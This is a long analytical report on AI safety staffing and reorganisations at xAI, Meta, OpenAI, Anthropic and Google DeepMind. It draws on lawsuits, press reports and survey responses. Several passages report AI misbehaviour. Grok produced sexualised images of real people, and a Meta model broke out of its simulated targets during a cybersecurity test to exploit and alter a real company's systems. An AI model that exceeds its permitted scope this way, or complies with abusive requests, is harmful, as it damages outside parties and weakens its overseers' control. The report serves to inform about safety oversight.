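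Kim alleges that he warned repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety made it virtually certain the company would break the law, with consequences "from fomenting discrimination to proliferating weapons of mass destruction". He says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Ba, Kim's supervisor, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim proposed. He also alleges that Ba fired him abruptly in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. His legal claims are retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carries the Reuters report.

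LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* includes two further allegations about Ba. Kim says Ba told him that "AI will kill us all anyway" as an argument for reaching superintelligence before competitors did. He also says Ba misrepresented data about the model Grok Code 1 to get around testing that European Union rules required.

The second of these is more useful to an outsider because a false statement about a model would have left documents, which a court can order a company to produce. For a private remark, the only evidence is the conflicting accounts of two men.

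If Kim is right about Ba, the person in charge of safety at xAI was the main obstacle to it. Ba's title would have hidden this from outsiders, who in 2025 would have seen a co-founder responsible for safety and taken it as a good sign. The two or three people on the safety team would have had nobody above them to take their side except Musk.

Field's sources describe Musk as an owner who wanted fewer restrictions, while Kim describes him as one who ordered tests that a subordinate failed to carry out. They may be talking about different things. Musk's reported complaints concern what Grok may say or draw, and Kim's allegations are mostly about testing, weapons and compliance with the law, so Musk could object to the first kind of safety and want the second. A lawyer might also see an advantage in Kim's version, since an employee who followed the owner's instructions is in a stronger position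 than one who resisted them. Ba had also left four months earlier, which made him easier to blame.

Kim has a personal stake in the case. He wants damages, and he filed when bad publicity could hurt SpaceX most. In the week before the suit, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit Hendrycks directs, announced Kim as its president, so his reputation for standing up for safety now matters to his career. These interests don't make his account false, and people who care about AI safety do tend to work at organisations like that one.

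His farewell post of October 2025 seems odd given the lawsuit. He wrote cheerfully that September had been his last month and that his group had built "some of the world's best systems to accelerate Grok's development". The opening of the post contains no hint of a dismissal or a quarrel over safety. A defence lawyer would probably bring this up, though engineers looking for their next job seldom accuse their last employer in a farewell post.

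xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit. The reports of June 2026 cover Kim's complaint and contain neither a defence from the companies nor a ruling.

### Grok's failures and their causes

Critics often point to Grok's public failures as proof that xAI had too few safety staff. Three of those failures have some documented connection to staffing or review.

In February 2025 Grok began to block results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company blamed one employee for changing the chatbot's instructions without approval. If that explanation is accurate, xAI lacked a rule that a second person must check such changes, and it could have introduced one without hiring anybody. The incident does fit what Field's second source said about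 engineers putting changes straight into the product.

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X, calling itself "MechaHitler" in one. Kim, who was running research tooling at the time, says in his lawsuit that he had to re-evaluate the system for political bias immediately afterwards. The safety team may have been too small to do the job itself, or Kim may have been the best person for it, having worked on Grok's post-training almost from the start.

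The sexualised images of the following winter are the best documented of the three incidents, and they show how hard it is to draw conclusions about staffing from an incident. Three safety leaders, Stark, Mu and Chen, announced that they were leaving in early December. xAI opened image editing to everyone on X the same month, and by the end of December users were digitally undressing strangers by the thousand. But someone who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to undress people had been common since the spring of 2025, when all three leaders were still at the company, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time. The fault was at least half a year older than their departure, and the main change in December was that more people could exploit it.

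More reviewers would not have helped much either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. That is about 190 a minute, far too many for people to inspect, so the protection had to be in the model or in an automatic filter. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that filters exist that can check whether a picture contains a child and make the system more cautious if it does. He said they also slow answers, require extra computing and lead to refusals of harmless requests. The people who run the product decide whether to accept those drawbacks, and by several accounts Elon Musk thought Grok already refused too much.

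In January, under pressure from regulators in several countries, X and xAI announced blocks on undressing real people in places where the law forbids such images. The blocks were incomplete, and the Washington Post found that users in the United States could still make the pictures in the Grok app. Still, the company introduced them within weeks, soon after its safety leaders had announced their exits. This speed suggests that a shortage of staff was not the main obstacle, although xAI may have moved engineers from other work.

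A larger team could still have helped. It might have had time to test the editing tool on photographs of real people before it reached everyone on X, or to answer the X employees who were looking for someone at xAI to warn. CNN's source wondered whether xAI still used Thorn and Hive, two outside services that detect child abuse material, and Thorn said it no longer worked directly with X. Replacing or supervising such a service takes staff. A small team could plausibly make an incident worse in these ways, but nobody has shown that any of them decided the outcome at xAI.

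Companies with far more safety staff have failures of the same type. Gold also notes that researchers have found sexualised videos of what appear to be minors made with Sora, OpenAI's video tool. Inferring anything about staffing from incidents would require comparing how often they happen at each company for a given amount of use, and no company publishes those figures. An internal record showing that xAI skipped a test because nobody was free to run it would be much better evidence, and a trial of Kim's case might produce one.

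### Hiring and cuts since the scandal

After January, xAI advertised for safety staff. These jobs may not all involve the safety of AI models, because "safety" in a job title can also mean safety on a social network or in a factory, and xAI now belongs to a rocket manufacturer.

One example is xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, a job opening in Bastrop, Texas, that has since closed. Here "safety" means content moderation. The manager leads analysts who act on posts that break the rules of X and Grok, handles appeals, and supervises the labelling of data that trains Grok to enforce those rules itself. xAI also wrote that the manager would help by "minimizing existential risks", a phrase that usually refers to human extinction, but none of the listed duties has much to do with that. The closest match in the advert is a preference for candidates with experience of red-teaming language models.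 The advert is undated, so it doesn't show whether xAI created the job before or after the scandal.

The second advert is more clearly a response to what had gone wrong. On 1 June 2026 the company posted xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), with "Imagine Safety" added to the title and a salary of $180,000 to $440,000. The engineer would build moderation and detection systems for Grok's images, video and audio, measure risks such as deepfakes, and respond to incidents. This is serious work, and the company might have avoided its worst scandal if someone had done it well in 2025, but it is all product safety. So were the post that the Washington Post quoted in February and the manager's job xAI was trying to fill at the time, which was to handle requests from the police. None of the advertised jobs involved studying whether xAI's models can be controlled or would help to make a weapon.

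A job advert shows that a company wanted to hire, but not whether it did. The Imagine Safety advert uses the name SpaceXSI, which Musk introduced only in October, so it was updated at least four months after the posting date. The job may still have been vacant then, but companies also replace their name across old adverts automatically.

In November SpaceX laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, most of the team that the engineer was supposed to join. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported the layoffs, citing people familiar with the matter. Infobae adds that a small group stayed to maintain the product and that SpaceX had not confirmed the cuts. Managers had reportedly decided to prioritize coding tools and the company's agent, Grok Bot.

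It is not known whether any safety engineers were among the 60. The layoffs still show a weakness of placing safety staff inside product teams, as xAI did with this post. Their jobs depend on the product's success, and a company that loses interest in a product may cut its staff but leave it running. Grok's video functions were still available to users after the layoffs, with far fewer people to notice a new form of abuse.

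Below the engineers, xAI has a much larger group that does some safety work, the tutors who label data for Grok. At its peak the group had more than 1,500 members. In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 of them and said it would hire ten times as many specialists, in fields including finance, medicine and safety. Jacobs's *Elon Musk's xAI lays off 500 in overnight restructuring* reports that just before the cuts, managers made the team take hastily arranged tests to help decide people's future roles. Some of the tests covered Grok's safety and red-teaming. Tutors with those skills could improve the model's refusals, but they carry out a policy that other people set. In June 2026 Jack Garabedian, an engineer from Starlink, became head of the group, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). He was appointed to run training data, and it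 remains unclear who took over safety from Ba, Mu and Stark.

xAI still had people working on safeguards in the autumn. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that when the company released the model in September, it claimed record results on two benchmarks that test whether a model blocks malicious requests, LatchBio for biology and HackerBench for cybersecurity. If these self-reported results hold up, "dead org" was no longer a fair description by then, at least for the part of safety work that teaches a model to refuse. However, a handful of post-training engineers could have achieved them without a safety team, and outsiders can't tell from the scores whether one was involved.

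## Meta: reorganisations and the present safety teams

Meta has said for years that about 40,000 people work on safety and security across its business, some 15,000 of whom review content. Most of the 40,000 deal with posts, adverts and accounts on Facebook and Instagram. The total can't be used to work out how many, if any, work on the risks of frontier models. If one in a thousand did, that would be 40 people, more than the 30 full-time equivalents in the narrow count of technical safety research at Google DeepMind.

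The two kinds of work also overlap. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the company turned its trust and safety guidelines into testable principles for Muse Spark, and taught the model both the rules and the reasons for them. A social network needs such guidelines anyway, so staff who wrote policy for Facebook may well have contributed to the product safety of a frontier model. Their experience is much less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or would resist human control. The people who do that work are in Meta's AI organisation, which the company has reorganised almost every year since 2022.

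### Responsible AI and the generative AI group

In September 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which considered the possible harms of new products, only a year after a vice president had praised it (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). The team covered Meta's products in general, so its closure has little bearing on language models.

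Responsible AI was a separate team and lasted a year longer. When Britain asked developers for their safety policies ahead of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Meta replied that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team". By 20 November it had split up the team. Most members moved to the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to build products, and the rest to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), citing The Information. Meta's spokesman Jon Carvill said the company would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development". IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* also reports his assurance that the former members would keep supporting such work across the company.

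So the November change moved people, and the reports of it mention no dismissals. They also don't give the team's size or how many members still had safety as their main job a year later. In its reply to the British government, Meta described the team's subjects as privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. These are serious matters, but only a small part of them would count as technical safety research as this comparison defines it. Critics often cite the split as the moment Meta gave up on AI safety, which overstates how much safety work Meta had to give up.

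The same reply credited FAIR, the research laboratory, with a decade of work on safer AI systems. It didn't identify a safety team there, and a laboratory that publishes on many subjects can describe much of its work this way. The evidence for the generative AI group is firmer. In December 2023 Meta released Purple Llama, a set of safety tools that included a filter called Llama Guard and tests of whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. Meta clearly still had people working on product safety, and on some dangerous-capability evaluation, weeks after it dissolved its Responsible AI team.

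### Superintelligence Labs and the cuts of 2025

In May 2025, after the disappointing launch of Llama 4, Meta split its generative AI organisation into a product team and AGI Foundations. FAIR stayed separate, except for one multimedia group. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that Meta cut no jobs and hoped smaller teams would develop products faster. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, told staff that the new structure would give each organisation "more ownership". It is unclear where the generative AI organisation's safety staff went.

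AGI Foundations lasted about three months. At the end of June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), led by Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI. In August Wang dissolved AGI Foundations and divided MSL into four parts: TBD Lab, a small laboratory for the largest models; FAIR; a product group under Nat Friedman; and infrastructure. By then, someone who joined Responsible AI in 2022 could have belonged to four different organisations without changing jobs. As with Musk's chart of xAI, none of MSL's four parts had safety in its name, though any of them could have contained a safety team.

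Meta cut about 600 jobs at MSL in October 2025. The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, which kept hiring. Wang argued that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Press reports did not break the cuts down by type of work, so the number of safety posts lost is unknown. There may have been some, because Meta had attributed its safety research to FAIR, and the product and infrastructure teams had probably inherited many of the people from Responsible AI.

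This history is harder for an outsider to interpret than that of xAI, where a few named people held safety posts and then announced that they were leaving. Meta's safety work moved between teams inside a company large enough to absorb it, and each move could be read as strengthening or weakening that work. A safety specialist who moves next to the engineers training Llama may gain influence over the model, but also gets a manager whose main task is to ship it. Meta published neither staff numbers nor examples of decisions that these specialists had changed. Without at least one of these, there is little basis for judging which reading is right.

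### Automated risk reviews

A different group of Meta employees reviewed new features before release for risks to privacy, children and users generally. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project, and software would instantly return a decision listing the risks and the requirements the team had to meet before launch. NPR also reported that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated cases.

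In October, Meta cut 600 posts at MSL and also laid off staff in its risk review organisation, more than 100 of them according to the New York Times. The company said automated checks had replaced much of the manual work and produced more consistent results.

These are the only reported layoffs at Meta of people whose job descriptions made them responsible for risk. But these employees reviewed changes to apps, and there is no indication that they tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A count of frontier safety staff should exclude them, along with X's spam engineers.

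Meta's case for automation is reasonable up to a point. If reviewers had to examine every change to a button, they had less time for changes that could hurt somebody. But the process for sorting risky changes from routine ones is weak, because the team that wants to launch a feature also describes it in the questionnaire, and people tend to leave out new dangers they haven't thought of. For example, a chatbot for teenagers can look like a routine update to a messaging app. Catching such mistakes depends heavily on how often the remaining reviewers also check the cases sorted as routine, and Meta has not released that figure.

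### The teams Meta named in 2026

Meta has become more open about its safety teams since then, though it had disclosed little before. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that in December 2025 Meta was the only one of five American companies that had not answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Meta answered the next survey, for summer 2026.

The survey response listed a Preparedness, Red Teaming and Alignment team in MSL and an AI Security team beside it. It didn't name any leaders because the survey hadn't asked for them. According to information from outside the survey, Summer Yue, who came from Scale AI, was director of alignment at MSL in early 2026. Neither team's size has been made public.

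Meta also left out the teams' missions, but its description of what it does around a release suggests part of the first team's work. Besides checking for dangerous capabilities, Meta tests its models with and without their safeguards, runs thousands of scenarios designed to find weaknesses, and uses automated systems to look for unexpected problems in live traffic. A team that works on preparedness, red-teaming and alignment would naturally do most of this. The name AI Security is vaguer, and that team could guard model weights against theft, protect agents from hackers, or do both.

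Meta made its most visible attempt to hire safety specialists in June 2026, just after the survey closed, when it recruited the three founders of Virtue AI and other members of their team. The startup sold automated red teaming and guardrails for AI systems, and had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the American standards agency NIST. Meta wanted the group to improve the internal testing of its models, according to Social Media Today's *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*. An internal memo described keeping Meta's agents "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" as a foundational task.

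According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, Bo Li and Dawn Song were to report to Friedman, and Sanmi Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. This split Meta's new safety hires between a product group and a research laboratory. The split may have been sensible, since Li and Song's expertise in securing agents was most useful where Meta was building them. As a result, though, even a complete staff list for the two teams in the survey would have missed all three.

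On 2 October, Ashley Gold (2026) reported in Semafor's *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting the Virtue employees go after four months. Meta spokesman Andy Stone put this down to clashing work styles and said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned", but that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

Stone's explanation is plausible, since large companies often hire whole startups, and founders who are used to running things often leave. But a company would give the same kind of explanation if the quarrel had been about safety, and the published accounts don't include Li, Song or Koyejo's side. The dismissals came ten days before Meta released Muse Wonder with a set of safety evaluations. Whoever ran them, Meta evidently did not need the Virtue team to stay for the launch, which is mild evidence that its other safety staff could do the job. Still,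 Meta recruited these experts to strengthen its testing and lost all three founders within four months, which at least shows that it has trouble keeping them.

Nobody has described Meta's frontier safety teams from the inside as Field's sources and Devin Kim described xAI. The lack of such accounts doesn't show that the teams are doing well, because former staff who expect legal trouble have good reason to stay quiet even if the teams are neglected. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids former employees to speak badly of the company, and for suppressing dissent in other ways.

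### The chatbot guidelines

The most damaging reports about Meta's AI in 2025 concerned its chatbots' conversations with children. In April the Wall Street Journal found that the bots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's testing manufactured and unrepresentative, but said it had taken extra measures against such use.

In August Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The rules allowed a bot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, though they forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a bot to produce false information if it labelled the information as false. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Stone said the examples about children were erroneous and contrary to the company's policies,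 and that Meta had removed them. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent.

According to Reuters, members of Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved these rules, as had its chief ethicist. It is hard to blame a lack of safety staff alone, because reviewers in several departments saw the document and left in the passage about children. Adding ten more reviewers under the same managers might have changed nothing. It is more plausible that staff at xAI had no time for such a review.

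This was a product safety failure under the organisation that preceded MSL, so it is weak evidence about the teams Meta has now. It is stronger evidence about what Meta's managers found acceptable, and many of them stayed. By the end of August, two weeks after the report, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers and to avoid romantic conversation with them. Meta acted quickly, as xAI did when it restricted Grok's images after a public scandal, so both companies could have made these changes earlier with the staff they had.

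### A test that reached a real company

On 5 August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* identifies the model as the recently released Muse Spark 1.1. Meta had hired Irregular, an Israeli security company, to test how well the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The model was supposed to attack only simulated targets, but an error in the setup gave it access to the internet, where it found and exploited a vulnerability in a real service. The Information reported that the model also altered the victim's internal environment, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

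Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular said the model had not escaped from a closed test environment or done anything technically sophisticated. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Hadas Gold, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that some test environments deliberately include limited internet access to imitate real attacks, and that a rare "issue in the setup" had occurred in this case. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

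The incident is poor evidence of thin staffing at Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose known safety teams are much larger, had just disclosed break-ins that resulted from tests by the same contractor, Irregular. A faulty environment caused all three incidents, and all three companies had relied on Irregular to build it properly. The incident counts slightly in Meta's favour, because it shows that an outside firm was testing Meta's models for dangerous cyber skills.

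How Anthropic and Meta learned of their incidents may reflect a difference in staffing. Anthropic found its incidents by going back through 141,006 evaluation runs, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026). Meta learned of its own from Irregular. Checking that many records takes people or good software, and perhaps Meta had too little of either. Or perhaps Irregular, which already knew about the fault from Anthropic's case, reached the right file first. Anthropic's staff had also failed to notice three break-ins while they were happening. Meta publicly confirmed its case the day The Information broke the story, so it is unclear how soon the company would otherwise have disclosed it.

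### The delay of Muse

On 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg offered his best evidence that safety concerns can change Meta's plans. He wrote on X that "Meta delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security" (ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post in full). He said Meta had done this as part of its ordinary work, without first asking competitors to do the same. The remark was pointed because the heads of rival companies were then calling for the whole industry to pace itself.

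It isn't clear what Meta delayed, because Muse is the name of both its model family and an AI assistant. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) took Zuckerberg to mean an advanced model. But six days before his post, Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) used the name for the assistant, reporting that Tulloch had put off his departure until its launch. The assistant fits Zuckerberg's words better, since he was writing about agents that people use and spoke of "shipping". The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts* describes an "extensive effort" to make an agent called Hatch safe before release, and Hatch may be a working name for the same product.

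If so, the delay mainly concerned product safety and security. An assistant that can read someone's messages or spend their money must resist strangers who try to trick it, and Meta would have faced lawsuits and angry customers if it had released one that didn't. Zuckerberg himself argued that users will reject agents that don't do what they ask and that liability gives laboratories a strong reason to prevent harm. Legal and commercial reasons alone could therefore explain the delay, which makes it weaker evidence of voluntary investment than it first appears. The incentives he described are real and work best for harms that customers notice and courts can value in money, but they work badly for a rare catastrophe whose damages would exceed what the company could pay.

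Zuckerberg has also expressed a view of safety that leaves less room for a team with the power to stop a release. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that he criticised laboratories that train more advanced models and don't release them, and that he believes safety comes from checks and balances, with capable AI in many hands. That view is compatible with postponing a product for a few months to fix it, but much harder to reconcile with withholding a finished model indefinitely, which a safety team might one day have to recommend.

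Still, several months is a long delay in this industry, especially for a company trying to catch up with its rivals. If the account is right, people at Meta had enough authority to make the company wait, or Zuckerberg was concerned enough to delay the launch himself. No comparable decision by xAI is known. The post doesn't give the original launch date or the faults that Meta's staff fixed during the delay, and launches are delayed for many reasons, some of which an executive would prefer not to disclose. Publishing both details would make Meta's claim far more convincing.

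## OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind: the comparison cases

Outsiders cannot easily check Zuckerberg's claim that Meta delayed a launch for safety, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made claims that are just as hard to check. The boldest was OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research. OpenAI also has the longest public record of forming and closing safety teams, partly because so many of its former staff have talked to reporters.

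### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its task was to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company had never kept this promise. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told him that it got its computing power through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that the total never came close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

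One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023. The promise could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, or 5 units in each, or one or two units a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not broken its promise by May 2024, because most of the computing power wasn't due yet. The 20% was also based on capacity in July 2023, so the promised amount became a smaller share of the total whenever OpenAI bought more chips. If capacity tripled, 20 units would be less than 7% of it.

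Rejecting the team's requests is harder to excuse than missing the percentage, because a company that meant to give the team a fifth of its computers would be unlikely to reject requests when the team had received far less.

The shortage limited the research. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the team couldn't pursue its more ambitious ideas. Five sources said the shortage had grown worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another source thought the shortage had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its budget. A headcount in early 2024 would have shown more than two dozen specialists and a well-known leader, but not the shortage or Sutskever's absence.

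Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded that they wanted to put more effort into testing the models under development and less into theories about controlling future ones. That is a respectable position, since researchers can check their ideas against a model that exists. It also favours the safety work a company needs anyway before releasing a product.

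Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. At the time, OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this clause and promised to fix it. If he kept his word, former OpenAI staff can speak more freely than former Meta staff, whose non-disparagement agreement FLI criticised. Counting complaints would then make OpenAI look worse than it should.

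### Kokotajlo's estimate

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He had worked there as a governance researcher from 2022 until April 2024, so he was no longer at the company for the last few months his estimate covers. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) supports his estimate by listing ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo's own departure makes eleven, which could account for most of the drop of about fourteen.

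At most 16 of the 25 people whom OpenAI reassigned in May can have been in his August count. If both figures are right, at least nine had by then either left the company or moved to work that he didn't regard as AGI safety. Kokotajlo said that some of those who remained had moved to other teams, where OpenAI let them continue similar projects.

He described the departures as people "sort of individually giving up", and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. He had lost trust in the company's leaders, and he admitted that he couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. Some prominent researchers thought fears about AI's threat to humanity were overblown. If they were right, OpenAI had lost little. One of them was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, and his view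 may help explain why Meta had no comparable team.

The estimate covers one kind of safety work at OpenAI in one year, before much of the company's growth, so it should not be used as a figure for OpenAI today. OpenAI's loss was also larger than the industry's, because some of these people continued the same work elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead alignment research, and Schulman followed in August.

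### Later closures and new leaders

| Team at OpenAI | Its work | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control of AI systems much more capable than people | Closed in May 2024; about 25 people reassigned |
| AGI Readiness | How prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Closed in late 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping AI safe, trustworthy and in line with human values, by OpenAI's description | Closed in February 2026; members reassigned |
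| Preparedness | Catastrophic risks from models and ways to contain them | Closed in July 2026 according to the Financial Times, which OpenAI denies |

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team dealt mainly with policy, and the company dissolved it around the time its head, Miles Brundage, left. Courthouse News reported that Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, testified in Musk's case against Altman that she left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams.

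OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) calls it the company's internal unit for alignment, and Gizmodo describes it as the apparent successor to Superalignment. OpenAI kept a separate alignment team, which Kolter listed in court testimony three months later, along with teams for safety systems, preparedness and model policy. The two descriptions could therefore mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI had no alignment researchers left.

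OpenAI told FLI in the summer of 2026 that its safety work was split between Safety Systems, led by Johannes Heidecke, and Alignment, led by Mia Glaese. That changed in July, when Heidecke told staff that he was leaving and OpenAI put Glaese in charge of both areas as vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems. By mid-August, OpenAI was calling her "our head of safety".

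Other senior people left at about the same time. Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment and then become OpenAI's "chief futurist", resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, also left in July, and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year in the job.

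OpenAI lost four senior people with safety or ethics duties in one summer, as many as xAI lost between December 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI immediately named successors, who took over teams whose existence Kolter had recently confirmed under oath, but no successors to xAI's leaders are known.

The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows that closing a team may change little. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the team's end and that OpenAI flatly denied it a day after her article appeared. Both sides agree that different research leaders are responsible for different dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI says that they all report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the headcount would be the same on either account.

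Constantin objects that no single team now looks at all of a model's risks together. This could matter for a model whose abilities are more dangerous in combination, such as one that is fairly good at both breaking into computers and working unsupervised for days. Two specialist groups might each find their part of the risk acceptable. Jain could combine their findings, if she has the time. OpenAI had hired a Head of Preparedness earlier in the year to deal with severe risks, but it did not mention that post in its denial.

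Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July merger by saying it would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. But it also puts them under a boss who is responsible for the model's progress, as Meta's moves of safety staff did.

Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Its 200 safety staff are 4.4% of 4,500. To keep that share at 8,000 employees, OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff, so the share would fall even if it hired 100 more people for safety.

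### Anthropic's four groups

Anthropic named four groups to FLI. Three do technical safety research: alignment science, interpretability and the frontier red team, which tests for dangerous capabilities. The fourth, Safeguards, deals with the misuse of released models and does much of the company's product safety work. Anthropic has shown a wider range of safety work than Meta, and a far wider range than xAI.

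Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, led one of several teams, so the company could replace him more easily than xAI could replace Norman Mu. According to Olson's column in Mint, Sharma's letter described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Olson adds that former employees of AI companies have rarely seen a model held back over safety concerns.

Another Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with dire warnings about where AI was heading. His case shows that resignations are a poor measure of staffing, because he left partly over an accident that summer involving OpenAI's agents.

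In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Adding them to the 119 safety staff in Glass.ai's outside count would more than double the total, to about 269. That would make Anthropic's research effort look much larger than it is, because the move added nobody to study alignment or test for dangerous capabilities.

Reliability work mostly keeps the service running and its results correct, and privacy work keeps customers' data confidential. Any software company pays for both. Information security is easier to count as safety work, but it isn't research into how models behave. If a third of the engineers had gone to each area, even a generous count of safety staff would include only 50 of them. Engineers on loan may also return to their products once the immediate problem is solved, whereas interpretability researchers stay in safety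 work.

The move could still be important. Fifty good security engineers might do more than fifty alignment researchers to prevent more break-ins like those during Anthropic's own tests.

### Google DeepMind and the rest of Google

The "extensive team" that Google DeepMind described to Olson could include people who spend only a few hours a month on safety. The 30 full-time equivalents in the narrow count of technical safety research would be 0.75% of the workforce of about 4,000 that Olson mentions. This percentage is only a rough guide because the two sources differ in date and method.

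Members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety group reported in August 2024 that it had grown by more than a third in 2023 and by more than a third again so far that year, or roughly 80% or more in total. These rates don't reveal the group's size, since it could have grown from 16 people to 29 or from 60 to 108. They do indicate that it was growing in the same months that, if Kokotajlo was right, OpenAI's equivalent staff shrank by nearly half.

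The group said that one part of it worked on alignment, including interpretability and the supervision of models more capable than their supervisors. Another part, called Frontier Safety, ran dangerous-capability evaluations and developed the company's safety framework. A separate team in the same organisation trained the current Gemini models to behave safely. A count of technical safety research would include both parts of the group but leave out most of the separate team.

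Google's other responsibility staff make it harder to decide who counts as safety staff. In April 2024 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved the Responsible AI teams from Google's research division into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. These teams had worked on subjects such as fairness and the social effects of AI. The transfer therefore increased Google DeepMind's safety staff without any new hiring if safety is defined broadly, but it may have added almost no one under a narrow definition.

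The move resembles Meta's break-up of its own Responsible AI team five months earlier, which drew far more criticism. The main difference is where the staff went, since Google DeepMind already had an established AGI safety group and Meta's generative AI organisation had no known equivalent. Neither YouTube's nor Facebook's moderators belong in a count of frontier safety staff.

Google DeepMind has had the least public dissent from safety staff of the three, with no series of public resignations like OpenAI's. Its safety staff may be content, or a large company with long experience of managing employees may be better at keeping disputes private.

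### The attack on Hugging Face

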